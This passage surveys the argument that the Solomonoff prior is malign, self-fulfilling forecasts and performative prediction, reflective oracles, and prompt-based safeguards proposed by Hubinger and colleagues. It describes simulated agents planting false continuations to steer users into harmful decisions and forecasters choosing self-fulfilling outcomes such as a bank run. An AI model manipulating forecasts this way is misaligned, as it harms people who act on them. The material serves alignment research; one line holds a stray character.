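Agents need fewer bits to single out some prefixes than others, and participants in the forum debate argue that the strings on which people base important decisions take the fewest. A civilisation can search through possible worlds for such decisions, list them and pick one. Christiano notes that if one string in a quadrillion is worth influencing, the search saves about 50 bits, the base-2 logarithm of a quadrillion.

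Agents can greatly increase the probability of a particular continuation. Suppose the true continuation of some prefix belongs to a string with a 500-bit program, while a false continuation that would persuade the user to do something harmful belongs to a string whose shortest ordinary program takes 900 bits. Without agents, the odds against the false continuation are $2^{400}$ to 1. If a program with agents can produce the same false string by singling out the prefix and adding the false continuation in a total of 510 bits, the odds against it fall to about 1,000 to 1. At 490 bits, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 in its favour.

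Critics of this step say that anything that makes a string important should also make it easy to describe directly. If "the data that matter most to this civilisation" is a short description, a program could use it to find the data and print the true continuation, without the added complexity of agents who decide whether to lie. Christiano answers that important data need not be simple to locate. The camera on a robot that makes major decisions is no simpler to locate than any other spot on Earth. A program that picked out the data by their importance would also have to define importance and specify the particular prior that people are using, which may take more bits than describing a world whose inhabitants work these things out for themselves.

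This makes some uses of a universal predictor riskier than others. Few civilisations would have any reason to target a year of recordings from an arbitrary weather station over billions of similar records. A prompt for the design of the first superhuman AI would be a high-priority target for many civilisations.

### Would a civilisation bother?

To copy our data, the agents need to simulate our world or something close to it, and do this for many possible users. The universal prior ignores running time, but the agents can't, because they could use the same computing power for things they value in their own world. Xu replies that the computation required is roughly fixed while the number of worlds they might influence is very large, and that some civilisations will have far more computing power than others. But if small historical details determine how people use the prior, the simulations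 have to be extremely precise, which requires more computation.

The agents also need a strange motive, since they never receive anything from the worlds they influence and never find out whether they succeeded. Wyeth suspects that caring about influence over all mathematically possible worlds may be a philosophical mistake. If most advanced civilisations come to agree, the agents' programs lose a corresponding share of their weight. Christiano has acknowledged that the argument also depends on decision theory. Nobody runs every program in the universal prior, so the agents would be acting on the chance that somebody elsewhere reasons about what they would do. If few agents consider this a reason to act, the argument weakens, and if none do, it fails.

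Interfering with the universal prior would also be pointless if every civilisation worked out that it was dangerous, because none would then use it. Xu thinks this equilibrium would not hold if some civilisations failed to notice the danger, for instance because they had enough computing power to start using a close approximation of the prior as soon as they thought of it.

Many willing civilisations might cancel each other out because they would want different things. Xu gives two replies. First, a program's weight falls exponentially with its length, so for any given machine a single simple world may hold most of the influence. Second, 100 equally powerful civilisations could each interfere with a probability of 1 percent, so that each would occasionally have full influence instead of always being cancelled out by the others. This second strategy requires some coordination between worlds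 that have no contact, and it is unclear how they would achieve it.

### Can the agents control the output?

The inhabitants of a simulated world can't see what their program prints. In the standard definition, the machine writes to an output tape and never reads from it, so nothing on the tape can affect their world. They might discover that their physics is simple and guess that they live inside a program, but no experiment would reveal which events the program turns into zeros and ones. One critic, who debated Christiano at length, considers this a fatal objection. For every rule that prints a 1 when something happens, another rule of the same length prints a 0, so the agents can't even know whether an action makes a 1 or a 0 more likely.

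Christiano replies that the agents don't need to know which output rule is used. They can guess the most probable one and act on it, and the worlds where they are right still have weight. The intended program has the same difficulty, because only a tiny fraction of possible output rules read the recordings of a particular camera. The agents have an advantage over a camera built for other reasons, because they can build signals that many simple rules would pick up. They might copy the data into the most energetic events in their universe, into patterns of matter as large as stars, or into enormous numbers of identical devices.

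The agents could not control some of the simplest output rules. A rule that reads a cell from the first moment of the simulation will have printed a great deal before any life exists, and a rule that reads a cell at every tick may be faster than any machine the agents could build. Xu answers that the simplest rules are just as useless to the intended program, which also has to start reading late and in a particular place. Large numbers can also have short descriptions, so specifying a late start does not necessarily take many bits. Wyeth is less sure about this and lists the bits needed to specify a late time among the obstacles.

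The critic eventually estimated how many bits the manipulative agents' program would need. The critic assigned 18 bits to a civilisation arising, 18 to the program having printed nothing before then, 40 to a correct guess about the output rule, 15 to a decision to copy important data and 5 to a decision to deviate, for a total of 96. The critic then proposed a program without agents that searches many worlds for important decisions and prints the data behind them without altering it, which would need an estimated 30 bits. Both programs would need the same number of additional bits to select our data from their lists, so the program without agents would need 66 fewer bits overall.

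This honest program is a stronger competitor than the intended program in Christiano's original argument, because it also uses the importance of the data. Christiano thought the estimates for the agents were much too high. He argued that a program could equally well search many worlds for signals made to be found, which should be easier to recognise than important decisions. The critic accepted that this would save a lot of bits and guessed that the two kinds of search might differ by only 8 to 15 bits. Even that difference corresponds to odds of between about 250 to 1 and 33,000 to 1, and the two sides did not agree on which program it favours.

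### Is it a mistake to take simulators seriously?

Wyeth used to think that it would be no objection to the universal prior if simulators held most of the weight. On this view, if sound reasoning from the evidence leads to the conclusion that we are probably in a simulation and that the simulators will intervene, then we should believe it too. The predictor would be right about its situation rather than manipulated.

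Wyeth changed this view after conversations at a conference on agent foundations. The universal prior does not assume that its data come from a predictor's sensors. A stream of bits could also describe the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. The intended program therefore needs extra bits to specify that the data come from a device connected to something that makes decisions. Simulators who target only decision-makers get most of that information without extra bits. But we already know, before looking at any data, that whatever makes our predictions runs on a computer in our world, so the intended program should not need extra bits to specify this. This error could be enough to favour the simulators over the intended program.

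Wyeth calls our world Predictoria and the simulators' world Adversaria, and quotes an accounting by Wei Dai, another participant in the debate. Suppose both worlds have the same laws of physics $P$ but different starting conditions. The two programs then have lengths of approximately

$$K(P) + K(\text{start}_{\text{Pred}} \mid P) + K(\text{pointer to the real predictor})$$

and

$$K(P) + K(\text{start}_{\text{Adv}} \mid P) + K(\text{pointer to a simulated predictor})$$

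Neither world's civilisation has to be described separately, because each arises from its world's laws and starting conditions. If the pointers are about equally long, a single simulation has about the same weight as the original. Wei Dai concludes that a trillion simulations would far outweigh the original, but this depends on how the program selects a simulation. Telling a trillion copies apart takes about 40 bits, and if the program has to include those bits, all the copies together have no more weight than a lone simulation would.

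Wyeth reduces the question to whether specifying Adversaria's physics takes more bits than specifying that the data come from an intelligent observer, and finds no clear answer. The argument also depends on many other conditions. Adversaria must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly quickly and have a great deal of computing power. Its inhabitants must care about other worlds, and may have to coordinate with rivals whose behaviour they cannot compute. Our predictor must be able to reason about Adversaria. Wyeth finds no logical flaw in the argument but guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice, and compares the argument to a proof of God's existence from the fact that one is a thinking being and not a rock.

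In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, David Matolcsi (2024) thinks that the part about Solomonoff induction is "not particularly load-bearing" and that a more general argument can replace it. If so, using a different prior would not be enough to remove the problem.

Vanessa Kosoy reaches a similar conclusion in a review of Xu's essay. Kosoy argues that any predictor, including a neural network, could be vulnerable if it prefers simple explanations, considers hypotheses that refer directly to its own observations, and can reason well enough to work out what kinds of civilisation exist in simple worlds. Kosoy imagines a powerful being whom wizards summon to save their world. The simulation hypothesis explains the laws of that world no better than ordinary physics does, but it explains very well why the being finds itself in the most important position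 in the world, because simulators would choose that position.

Another commenter finds it hard to imagine being more than 95 percent confident in such an argument, given how uncertain this style of reasoning is. Kosoy replies that ordinary caution would not help a predictor of this type, because the simulators' hypothesis explains enough bits that the true hypothesis leaves unexplained to win by an astronomical margin. In both Wyeth's diagnosis and Kosoy's second ingredient, those bits arise because the predictor has hypotheses about its data but no prior knowledge of where in the world it is.

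### Refusing to be influenced

Simulators go to this trouble only if they expect to benefit. A commenter on Wyeth's post therefore suggests that the problem belongs more to decision theory than to the theory of prediction. Simulators would have no reason to target a user who would ignore them whatever they did, so the manipulative programs would not exist. Governments that refuse to pay ransoms use the same reasoning to remove the incentive for kidnapping.

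Another commenter makes the obvious reply that a decision-maker needs a picture of the situation before applying any decision theory, and the prior supplies that picture. Someone who refuses to pay a ransom knows that there is a demand, but nothing marks a manipulated belief as manipulated, so someone with a corrupted forecast sees only that one plan will apparently work and another will fail.

A policy of refusal could still work if it did not require the user to recognise manipulation. A user could decide in advance never to rely on a universal predictor for certain kinds of decision, and simulators who could foresee this would leave those decisions alone. But the user would then go without the forecasts they wanted. The user also has to adopt the policy themselves, because a pure predictor has no policy of its own. Hubinger and colleagues consider a predictor that dismisses the simulation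 hypothesis in the way a principled person dismisses blackmail. They object that developers would probably have to train something more like an agent to get this behaviour, which is what using a predictor was meant to avoid.

### A published machine and a step limit

Christiano's argument is about an ideal predictor with an unspecified reference machine. Anyone who built an approximation would have to choose a machine, and might publish its specification. There is no obvious choice. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) describes the selection of a universal machine as a big open question with no answer in sight.

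Civilisations in other worlds could find the machine's specification by simulating us, or guess it if the machine is simple enough. A popular standard machine would attract more of their attention, since many users would rely on it. AI systems and people in our own world could read the published specification. An agent here could then work out which prompts leave the intended process with little weight, and write texts to match.

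Publication also has the advantage that outsiders can examine the short programs. BrainPhoque has seven instructions, so there are about 282 million programs of ten instructions, and a computer can run them all for a limited number of steps. But inspection soon becomes impossible as programs get longer. Xu estimates that a program for a world with a civilisation would take 16 bytes, and there are about $10^{38}$ programs of that length.

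A step limit changes the argument much more, because the bounded prior excludes slow programs and so leaves agents too little time to evolve. Even a small world of a million cells needs $10^{12}$ updates to run for a million ticks, which is hardly enough for a civilisation to develop. Any remaining agents would have to be written more or less directly into the program, which takes more bits. Wyeth observes that if a program already contains a description of intelligence, using it to point to our predictor would be simpler than adding Adversaria.

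The same limit excludes the intended program, as another comment on Wyeth's post points out, because simulating our universe from the beginning takes far too long. That leaves fast approximations competing with one another, and some of them may themselves be compact predictors. A defender of the bounded prior replies that its total loss exceeds that of any program within the limits by at most that program's length. But this guarantee, like Solomonoff's, limits only total loss, so a compact predictor with goals could stay well within the bound and save its errors for a moment that mattered.

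The step limit also makes it harder for agents to understand the predictor they want to influence. *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (nostalgebraist, 2024) started a discussion of whether they can do so at all. The argument depends on a gap between the computing power needed to use the prior and the power needed to understand it well enough to control it. A step limit makes this gap easy to calculate. Running every program of up to 100 bits takes about $2.5 \times 10^{30}$ times as many steps as the limit allows a single program, so an agent inside one of those programs has to anticipate the forecasts with that many times less computing power.

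One reply in the discussion is that such gaps are common. Different algorithms often need very different amounts of computation to solve the same problem, and running every program is one of the least efficient ways to predict anything. The agents need to predict only the next stretch of one user's data, and they might find a good shortcut for that. They may also have to predict what rival agents in other programs will do, and those rivals are modelling the same prior with equally crude methods. It is an open question whether these estimates of other agents' estimates converge or become less accurate with each level.

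## Forecasts that change what they predict

Even if no program in the prior contained an agent, a forecast could steer events, because people read forecasts and act on them. For example, a newspaper's prediction of a bank run may cause the run by prompting readers to withdraw their money. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this made accurate public predictions of social events impossible. Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, showed in 1954 that an accurate public prediction can exist, as Heitzig (2026) recounts in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*.

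Let $p$ be the published probability of a run, and $f(p)$ the true probability once people have read the forecast. The forecast is accurate if

$$f(p) = p$$

A value of $p$ with this property is a fixed point of $f$. If small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the true probability, $f$ has at least one fixed point, because a continuous curve from the left edge of the unit square to the right edge must cross the diagonal. When nobody reacts to the forecast, $f$ is constant and its only fixed point is the true probability. A self-fulfilling forecast is a fixed point that is accurate only because somebody published it.

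### Two accurate forecasts for one bank

Suppose depositors stay calm if the forecast probability $p$ of a bank run is below 30 percent, and the actual probability $f(p)$ is then 5 percent. If $p$ is 30 percent or higher, they rush to withdraw their money, and $f(p)$ is 99 percent. The expected log loss of the forecast is $-f(p)\log_2 p - (1-f(p))\log_2(1-p)$.

| Published forecast | True probability of a run | Expected log loss |
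|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.29 bits |
| 20% | 5% | 0.42 bits |
| 60% | 99% | 0.74 bits |
| 99% | 99% | 0.08 bits |

Only the forecasts of 5 and 99 percent are accurate. A forecaster who knows how depositors react and wants only the lowest expected loss will publish 99 percent and cause the run, because a nearly certain event is easier to predict than one with a 5 percent chance. If calm depositors lowered the chance of a run to 0.1 percent, the calm forecast would have an expected loss of about 0.01 bits, and the same forecaster would publish it and keep the bank safe. An accurate forecast scores better when the outcome is more predictable, whether or not the outcome is good.

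### What scoring rules reward

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Log loss is proper, and so is squared error, which compares the forecast with 1 if the event happens and with 0 if it doesn't. Both results assume that the forecast does not affect the event. McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956, according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), but most later work leaves it unstated.

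In the bank example, the forecaster with the best score at least publishes an accurate number. With a milder reaction, even this can fail. Suppose the true probability of a run is $f(p) = 0.24 + 0.2p$, so that 30 percent is the only fixed point. The expected squared error is then

$$f(p)(1-p)^2 + (1-f(p))\,p^2 = 0.24 - 0.28p + 0.6p^2$$

which is lowest at a forecast of about 23.3 percent. The true probability after this forecast is 28.7 percent. The forecaster understates the risk by more than five percentage points because a lower forecast makes a run less likely, and the rarer event is easier to predict.

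*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) showed that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world in this way, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids the problem in a model with audits. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives more general results. For every strictly proper rule, there is a world with a single fixed point where some other forecast scores better. The paper also proves that if the reaction function is drawn randomly from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, unless it gives some outcome a probability of exactly zero or one.

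They also give an upper bound on the error. With squared-error scoring and two outcomes, the error is at most the slope of $f$ times the forecast's distance from 50 percent. In the milder bank example, this bound is 0.2 times 26.7 points, or 5.3 points, which is exactly the forecaster's error. They simulated forecasts over five outcomes with 948 random linear reactions. The best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities, and the largest possible distance is about 1.4.

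A special scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small if there are only two outcomes and the slope of $f$ has a known bound, but it has to penalize some errors far more than others. With a slope of up to 1 and a permitted error of 0.01, the rule that Oesterheld and colleagues construct penalizes a small misreport about 130,000 times as heavily near 67 percent as near 50 percent. They prove that any rule with the same guarantee must be lopsided in this way. For three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Even the two-outcome rule rewards some fixed points more than others, and the one it rewards most is always the lowest or the highest.

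### Reaching a fixed point by retraining

A learning system can also reach a fixed point without comparing the consequences of different forecasts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) distinguishes performatively optimal predictors from performatively stable ones. An optimal predictor has the lowest loss when each predictor is scored on the data that follow its own deployment. A stable predictor has the lowest loss when all predictors are scored on the data that follow the stable predictor's deployment. Oesterheld et al. show that under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points.

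Repeated retraining can make forecasts settle near a fixed point, where the forecast matches the true probability. Oesterheld and colleagues describe an example about a bank, with fixed points at 10, 60 and 90 percent. If the first forecast is 50 percent, the true probability is 47.6 percent. A system that repeatedly adopts the true probability as its next forecast ends up close to 10 percent. If it starts at 70 percent, the true probability is 71.8 percent, and its forecasts rise towards 90 percent. The first forecast determines the outcome, and the system never compares the two possible futures.

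*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) generalizes this result, proving that every online learning method whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds converges to performative stability. Regret is the method's extra loss compared with the best single predictor in hindsight.

Oesterheld and colleagues consider procedures of this kind potentially safer, because the system reports honestly and does not select a fixed point to serve a goal. But a chance initialisation can still cause a bank run. Forecasts near 90 percent would be followed by runs about 90 percent of the time, so the predictor's record would look excellent. Such a predictor fits the definition of stability in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), because nobody can refute its optimality from the data it induces.

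Heitzig accepts that forecasts influence people, since people ask for them in order to act on them. Heitzig sees the danger in letting the forecaster choose between several accurate answers. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and 10, 80 and 90 percent would each become accurate if announced. Heitzig proposes answering with a set of probabilities instead. A rule fixed in advance picks the smallest set that exactly matches the probabilities that could result from people acting on any part of it.

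If the chance of success with no forecast is 40 percent, the set lies between 10 and 40 percent and leaves out the two optimistic answers. A variant that includes every self-fulfilling answer gives the whole range from 10 to 90 percent, which treats the answers evenly but gives the founder very little information. Either rule takes the choice away from the forecaster, but the designers still have to choose a rule.

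### Why past data leave the question open

Most language models learn from text that people wrote before the models existed. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a model's own forecasts never influenced this text, so training does not reward the model for taking its influence into account. Training does not penalise the model for doing so either, because the text contains no case in which the model's forecast should have changed the outcome and didn't. Whether the model accounts for its influence when it forecasts the future therefore depends on how it generalises. The text does include many examples of people reasoning about how others will respond to a prediction, and the model can learn from these.

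A model might follow the chain of reactions for a few steps and then stop. Hubinger and colleagues don't think this is necessarily dangerous, but they worry that nobody knows which starting assumption the model would use. In the bank example with three fixed points, a starting guess of 50 percent leads towards a safe bank, while 70 percent leads towards a run.

They are more concerned about a model that searches for a forecast consistent with its own effects. Even if the model is optimising only the accuracy of the current forecast, its best choice is a fixed point at which the outcome is nearly certain. This favours highly predictable worlds, which may be bad, since dead people are easier to predict than living people. Finding an exact fixed point is computationally hard, but an approximate search would raise the same concern.

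People might refuse to act on forecasts that lead to disaster. Hubinger and colleagues reply that the search would then favour predictable futures that look good to the reader, and people judge complicated distant futures poorly. A forecast of an obviously bad outcome can also come true if each person gains by acting on it. If a trusted model predicts that a stock will fall, every shareholder does better by selling, even though all of them would prefer the price to rise.

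This argument describes what a score-maximising forecaster would do. Hubinger and colleagues claim only that models could plausibly maximise predictive accuracy, not that they generally will. The results on scoring rules make the incentive precise, but they don't establish whether a network trained on fixed text would respond to it. A network that has learned to predict each symbol from the preceding ones might have no mechanism for comparing the effects of its possible answers.

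The incentive can also appear within a single conversation. If a user feeds a model's output back to it as part of the next prompt, early predictions affect how hard the later ones are. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a more agentic model might choose early predictions to make the later ones easier.

### Predictors that predict one another

A forecast can affect its own outcome even if it is kept secret. Suppose nobody reads predictor A, but the public reads predictor B, which tries to predict A's output. What happens to the bank then depends on B's forecast, which depends on A's. To forecast what happens to the bank, A has to predict B's forecast, so it still has to account for its own output.

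The feedback could be even stronger if the two predictors were trained in similar ways. A might then treat B's output as practically the same as its own. If A settles on 99 percent, it can expect B to publish 99 percent and cause the run. Hubinger and colleagues call this case essentially equivalent to the original self-fulfilling forecast, even though A's output has no direct effect on anyone. This complicates proposals such as asking only about the past, or using the counterfactual oracle from *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), which learns only from cases where nobody sees its answer.

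### A universal predictor in a world that reacts to it

Solomonoff's bound assumes a computable source, so it may not hold in a world that reacts to $M$, but $M$ can still predict well there. Suppose the world writes a 1 whenever $M$ gives 1 a higher probability than 0, and writes a 0 otherwise. If $M$初 favours 1 at the start and each further 1 raises its probability, the world writes ones forever. A very short program prints that sequence, so $M$ soon predicts it almost perfectly, using a hypothesis that does not refer to $M$. With a reference machine that made 0 more probable at the start, the same world would write zeros forever. $M$ reaches a fixed point in both cases, although it does not search for one, and the choice of reference machine determines which one it reaches.

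In other worlds, $M$ keeps making errors. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, describes a sequence constructed by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane in which every second bit repeats the bit before it. The construction uses $M$'s own forecasts to choose the remaining bits so that, infinitely often, $M$ gives the repeated bit a probability that stays clearly below one. $M$ therefore never fully learns the repetition rule, even though it is simple and has no exceptions. The normalised version of $M$, which Grau-Moya and colleagues train their networks to approximate, does learn every deterministic computable rule of this kind.

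Unlike the ideal predictor, networks are computable, so a program can contain a bank, its depositors and a copy of a trained network. The unbounded prior gives this program some weight, though it may be tiny, because a network with a million parameters stored at 8 bits each adds 8 million bits to the program. Including the training code instead might save most of those bits, but the program would then have to repeat the training run before it could produce any output.

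A step limit can exclude both versions. A single forecast from a network with a million parameters takes about a million multiplications, while each program in the BrainPhoque experiment could run for only 1,000 steps. A world that used the exact bounded predictor would exceed the limit by even more, because computing that predictor's forecasts means running every program within the limits.

However, a hypothesis may not need to simulate the network. If the data contain each published forecast followed by what happened, a short program can read the forecast and predict a run whenever the figure is 30 percent or more. This program could predict the depositors' reaction but not the network's next forecast.

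Training on random programs gives a network no practice with such loops, because its forecasts don't change what a program prints. As with training on past text, attention to the forecasts' effects is neither rewarded nor penalised. Small random programs also contain none of the human reasoning about predictions that a model can pick up from text. The self-play method of Cowsik and colleagues is a partial exception, because the learner's progress affects which programs the generator writes next, but the learner's forecasts still don't affect a program's output once it is written.

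### Predictors that include themselves

When a predictor's hypotheses omit its own world, adding that world may not fix the problem, because the addition changes the predictor, and a world containing the new predictor may differ from the one added. Game theorists met the same difficulty with players who try to learn each other's strategies, and call it the grain-of-truth problem. A predictor has a grain of truth if its prior gives the true world positive weight. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that a solution requires a class of hypotheses rich enough to contain the predictors defined over it.

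*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) shows how to build such classes. An oracle here is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. A program can query a reflective oracle about whether some program, possibly one that uses the same oracle, outputs 1 with probability above a given threshold. If the probability equals the threshold, the oracle may answer at random.

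The oracle's random answers remove a paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own chance of printing a 1 is above one half, then prints a 0 if the answer is yes and a 1 if the answer is no. Any fixed answer would be false, because the program would always print a 0 after a yes and a 1 after a no. But if the oracle answers by flipping a fair coin, the program prints a 1 exactly half of the time, which is the one case in which the oracle may answer at random. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano prove that an oracle can be consistent in this way for all programs at once.

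*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) uses reflective oracles to define a class of worlds that can contain other Bayesian agents reasoning about the same class. Kusum applies the idea to pure prediction. The reflective predictor's hypotheses include everything a program can construct from the predictor's forecasts, and this is enough to learn the rule on which $M$ failed.

This is because the class contains a hypothesis that copies the predictor's forecast for every unrestricted bit and gives each repeated bit a probability of one. The predictor's total log loss can therefore exceed this hypothesis's by at most a fixed number of bits, which depends on the length of the rule. The two have the same loss on the unrestricted bits, so the whole difference comes from the repeated ones. If the fixed number is 100, the predictor can make at most 100 fifty-fifty guesses about repeated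 bits, whatever produces the unrestricted bits.

Kusum also proves that the reflective predictor is calibrated on every sequence. If it keeps giving forecasts close to 70 percent, those events happen close to 70 percent of the time in the long run. If the world always did the opposite of what the predictor considered more likely, the predictor could be calibrated only by keeping nearly all its forecasts close to 50 percent. But calibration does not help anyone choose between fixed points. Over a long series of identical banks, a predictor that always forecast 5 percent would be calibrated, and so would one that always forecast 99 percent.

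Meulemans and colleagues propose an alternative, the reflective universal inductor. Its oracle answers questions about the predictor's own forecasts instead of the behaviour of arbitrary programs. They prove that such a predictor exists and that its forecasts converge to the truth in every world in its class, including worlds that contain agents who use it. The inductor also avoids an arbitrary feature of reflective oracles, which have to assign a 0 or a 1 to programs that never print anything. However, all agents that use the inductor must share one prior, and they can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

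These results show that a predictor can have accurate beliefs about a world that reacts to it, but they do not determine which accurate beliefs it will have. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether its own chance of printing a 1 is above one half, then prints a 1 if the answer is yes and a 0 if it is no. An oracle that always answers yes is consistent, because the program then always prints a 1. An oracle that always answers no is also consistent, as is one that answers by flipping a fair coin. Each answer is self-fulfilling, like a forecast of a bank run, and the definition of a reflective oracle permits all three. Meulemans and colleagues likewise say it is unclear whether their inductor is unique for a given prior.

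The constructions are also far from anything people could build. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning a computer can produce guesses that approach the oracle's answers, but with no way to tell how close they are. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) notes that it is hard to justify assuming that all agents use the same oracle. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that an agent built on reflective oracles still has unlimited computing power. A trained network has neither an oracle nor unlimited computing power, so a convergence theorem for a reflective predictor is weak evidence about how the network would treat its own influence.

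### Seeking a fixed point and imitating someone who does

$M$ computes its forecast as a ratio of two sums over programs. This calculation does not compare the consequences of possible forecasts, so $M$ does not search for fixed points. A trained network could make such a comparison, because training determines only how well the network predicts, not how it computes its predictions.

Any predictor can also produce a strategically chosen forecast by imitating an author who would write one. Suppose the prompt is the opening of a report by an AI forecaster known for maximising its score. In the bank example, a good prediction of the report's next line is "99 percent", because the forecaster would publish that figure. Training favours this behaviour if the training text includes strategic forecasts, because predicting them well lowers the loss.

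The source of the behaviour determines what would change it. If the network itself searches for fixed points, a prompt that implies a different author may make no difference. If the network imitates a strategic author, a prompt that implies a more straightforward author could change the answer, but removing the search from the network would not.

In the universal prior, the strategic author may be an agent inside a program. Such agents normally lose weight whenever they make a false prediction, which is why the simulators in the earlier example could cause at most ten errors. They can avoid this loss by making self-fulfilling predictions. Suppose manipulative hypotheses predict a run with certainty, while all the others ignore the effect of the forecast and give a run a probability of 5 percent. If the manipulative hypotheses hold just over 26 percent of the posterior, the combined forecast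 reaches 30 percent and the depositors panic. When the run happens, the other hypotheses lose 95 percent of their weight, and the manipulative share rises to about 88 percent. A hypothesis that included depositors' reactions to published forecasts, based on data from earlier banks, would also have predicted the run and kept nearly all of its weight.

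## Safeguards that choose the conditioning text

Although users of a predictor can't choose its prior, they can choose the conditioning text. Hubinger and colleagues consider eight ways of choosing it that might keep AI authors or self-fulfilling forecasts out of the answer. Their proposals are meant for a language model that knows a good deal about our world, and most rely on that knowledge. A network trained only on random programs lacks it, so many of the proposals fail for this network before manipulation becomes an issue.

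### Describing a world with little AI

The most direct proposal is to describe a world in which nobody could have built a dangerous AI. A prompt could include news that a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips, or that investors have abandoned AI research. Hubinger and colleagues also consider a nuclear war that sets civilisation back but leaves enough safety researchers alive to continue their work for a long time. The event can be undesirable, as long as it slows AI down and the predictor assigns it a reasonable probability.

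Suppose the predictor gives a 0.1 percent chance that a manipulative AI already exists, and a 10 percent chance that somebody will build one before the date of the predicted text. Conditioning on news of a disaster rules out the future AI, but an existing one could have faked the news. If the disaster had a 10 percent chance, the remaining risk is about 1 percent. If it had a 1 percent chance, the remaining risk is about 9 percent, barely lower than the original 10 percent.

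Before conditioning on a future event, a user can check the probability the predictor assigns to it. This is harder for events that should already have happened. Asking only about the near future also lowers the chance that a new AI will have appeared by then, with the usual drawback that an impressive human result becomes less probable.

Once the ideal predictor has seen enough data to locate our world, such news removes weight from programs in which somebody here builds an AI. But simulators in another world gain weight relative to the intended program if they need fewer bits to anticipate the report than the intended program needs to account for the disaster.

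A mixed network can also use the news if the prompt still resembles real text, as a war report in ordinary newspaper prose should. A long list of artificial conditions might instead increase the share of the random programs.

### Describing safe AI

An answer predicted to come from an AI could still be safe if that AI is well behaved. A prompt could therefore state that every major laboratory builds its AI using a method the user considers safe.

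Hubinger and colleagues argue that even someone who knows a safe method can gain from describing it in a prompt instead of using it directly, because the prompt can add things the real world lacks, such as better coordination between laboratories or more thorough testing. A prompt can also report that a technique works while describing it only superficially. If the predictor gives the technique a 50 percent chance of working, and a report of success is four times as likely if it does work, the report raises that chance to 80 percent. But if the predictor is certain that the technique fails, the report can only be evidence of a mistake or of manipulation. Every added statement also makes the prompt less probable, bringing it closer to the lowest probability that is still safe.

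Hubinger and colleagues see this mainly as a backup for a prompt that tries to exclude AI altogether. If the predicted author is another predictor, itself imitating a third, a description of safe methods could still influence which AI is at the end of the chain. Using this as the main strategy would require a very good idea of how to align a powerful AI, which they did not think anyone had.

The universal prior also includes AIs and civilisations to which the description does not apply. A laboratory's announcement contains no information about the goals of whoever might be simulating that laboratory, so for the ideal predictor the proposal works only against AIs in our own world. A mixed network can learn what the announcement means from real text, but a network trained only on random programs cannot.

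### Predicting the past

Asking a predictor about the past lowers the risk that it predicts a manipulative AI. If it learns only from data up to 2015, the risk depends on how probable a manipulative AI was in 2015. A forecast about the past also can't cause the events it describes. Developers could train the predictor only on old data and ask about the period between the end of that data and the predictor's construction. Alternatively, they could train it on newer data and write prompts about a past that did not happen.

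Researchers already train models on old data for other purposes. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents models of Polish from before 1918, describes several such projects. ChronoGPT has yearly versions from 1999 to 2024, each trained only on text available by its date, so that people can test forecasts without information from the future. The 4-billion-parameter Ranke-4B has versions with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model introduced in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), was trained on 54 billion tokens of pre-1913 text.

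These projects show that enforcing a cutoff takes work. TypewriterLM's developers cleaned the corpus strictly and built a test to detect leaks of later information. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) counts a test item as leaked if it appears in either the original training text or the fine-tuning examples, so both must predate the cutoff. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), on a classical Chinese model, describes a common check. The model should predict text from after the cutoff less well, and researchers compare this decline with a control model's.

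An early cutoff reduces the training data and removes useful knowledge. A model trained on text up to 1913 is unlikely to predict an AI author, but it also can't continue a paper about AI. Hubinger and colleagues suggest assembling datasets now that are large and rich enough to remain useful for training well into the future. They also point out that even with a clean cutoff, the predictor's own existence is a clue about later events. A predictor that takes its size or architecture into account might predict only histories that lead to its own creation, and so end up predicting itself, which the user wanted to avoid.

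Prompts that describe an invented past allow the model to be trained on newer data, but they contradict that data. A model trained on text up to 2022 has evidence that there was no nuclear war in 2020. If a prompt reports one, the model may treat the report as fiction or as the work of a manipulative AI. Tests of an early GPT-3.5 model by Hubinger and colleagues suggest that putting a date in a prompt can be a poor way to control the model. The model often judged newspaper articles inauthentic if they were dated after 2022, but it could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100. It also accepted a report on midterm elections dated to years without midterms. Hubinger and colleagues propose labeling training documents with their dates and web addresses, so that a prompt can use the same labels.

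The outputs of random programs are undated and contain no history of our world, so a network trained only on them cannot learn to predict text from a past period. A network trained on both program outputs and real text can respect a date cutoff if all of its real text does, because the program outputs add no later news. These outputs might also make up for some of the text the cutoff excludes, though this would need testing.

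For the ideal predictor, a user can end the record in 2015. This doesn't address the risk from simulators, and it removes data that might have ruled out some of the wrong programs.

### Splitting a task into short runs

A prediction that covers ten years of research has to account for the AI systems that people might build in those years. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest dividing the research into parts and running many short predictions in parallel. The parts have to be independent, because if a user feeds one answer into the next prompt, that prompt shows a year of research appearing overnight, which is less probable than the same research appearing over a year.

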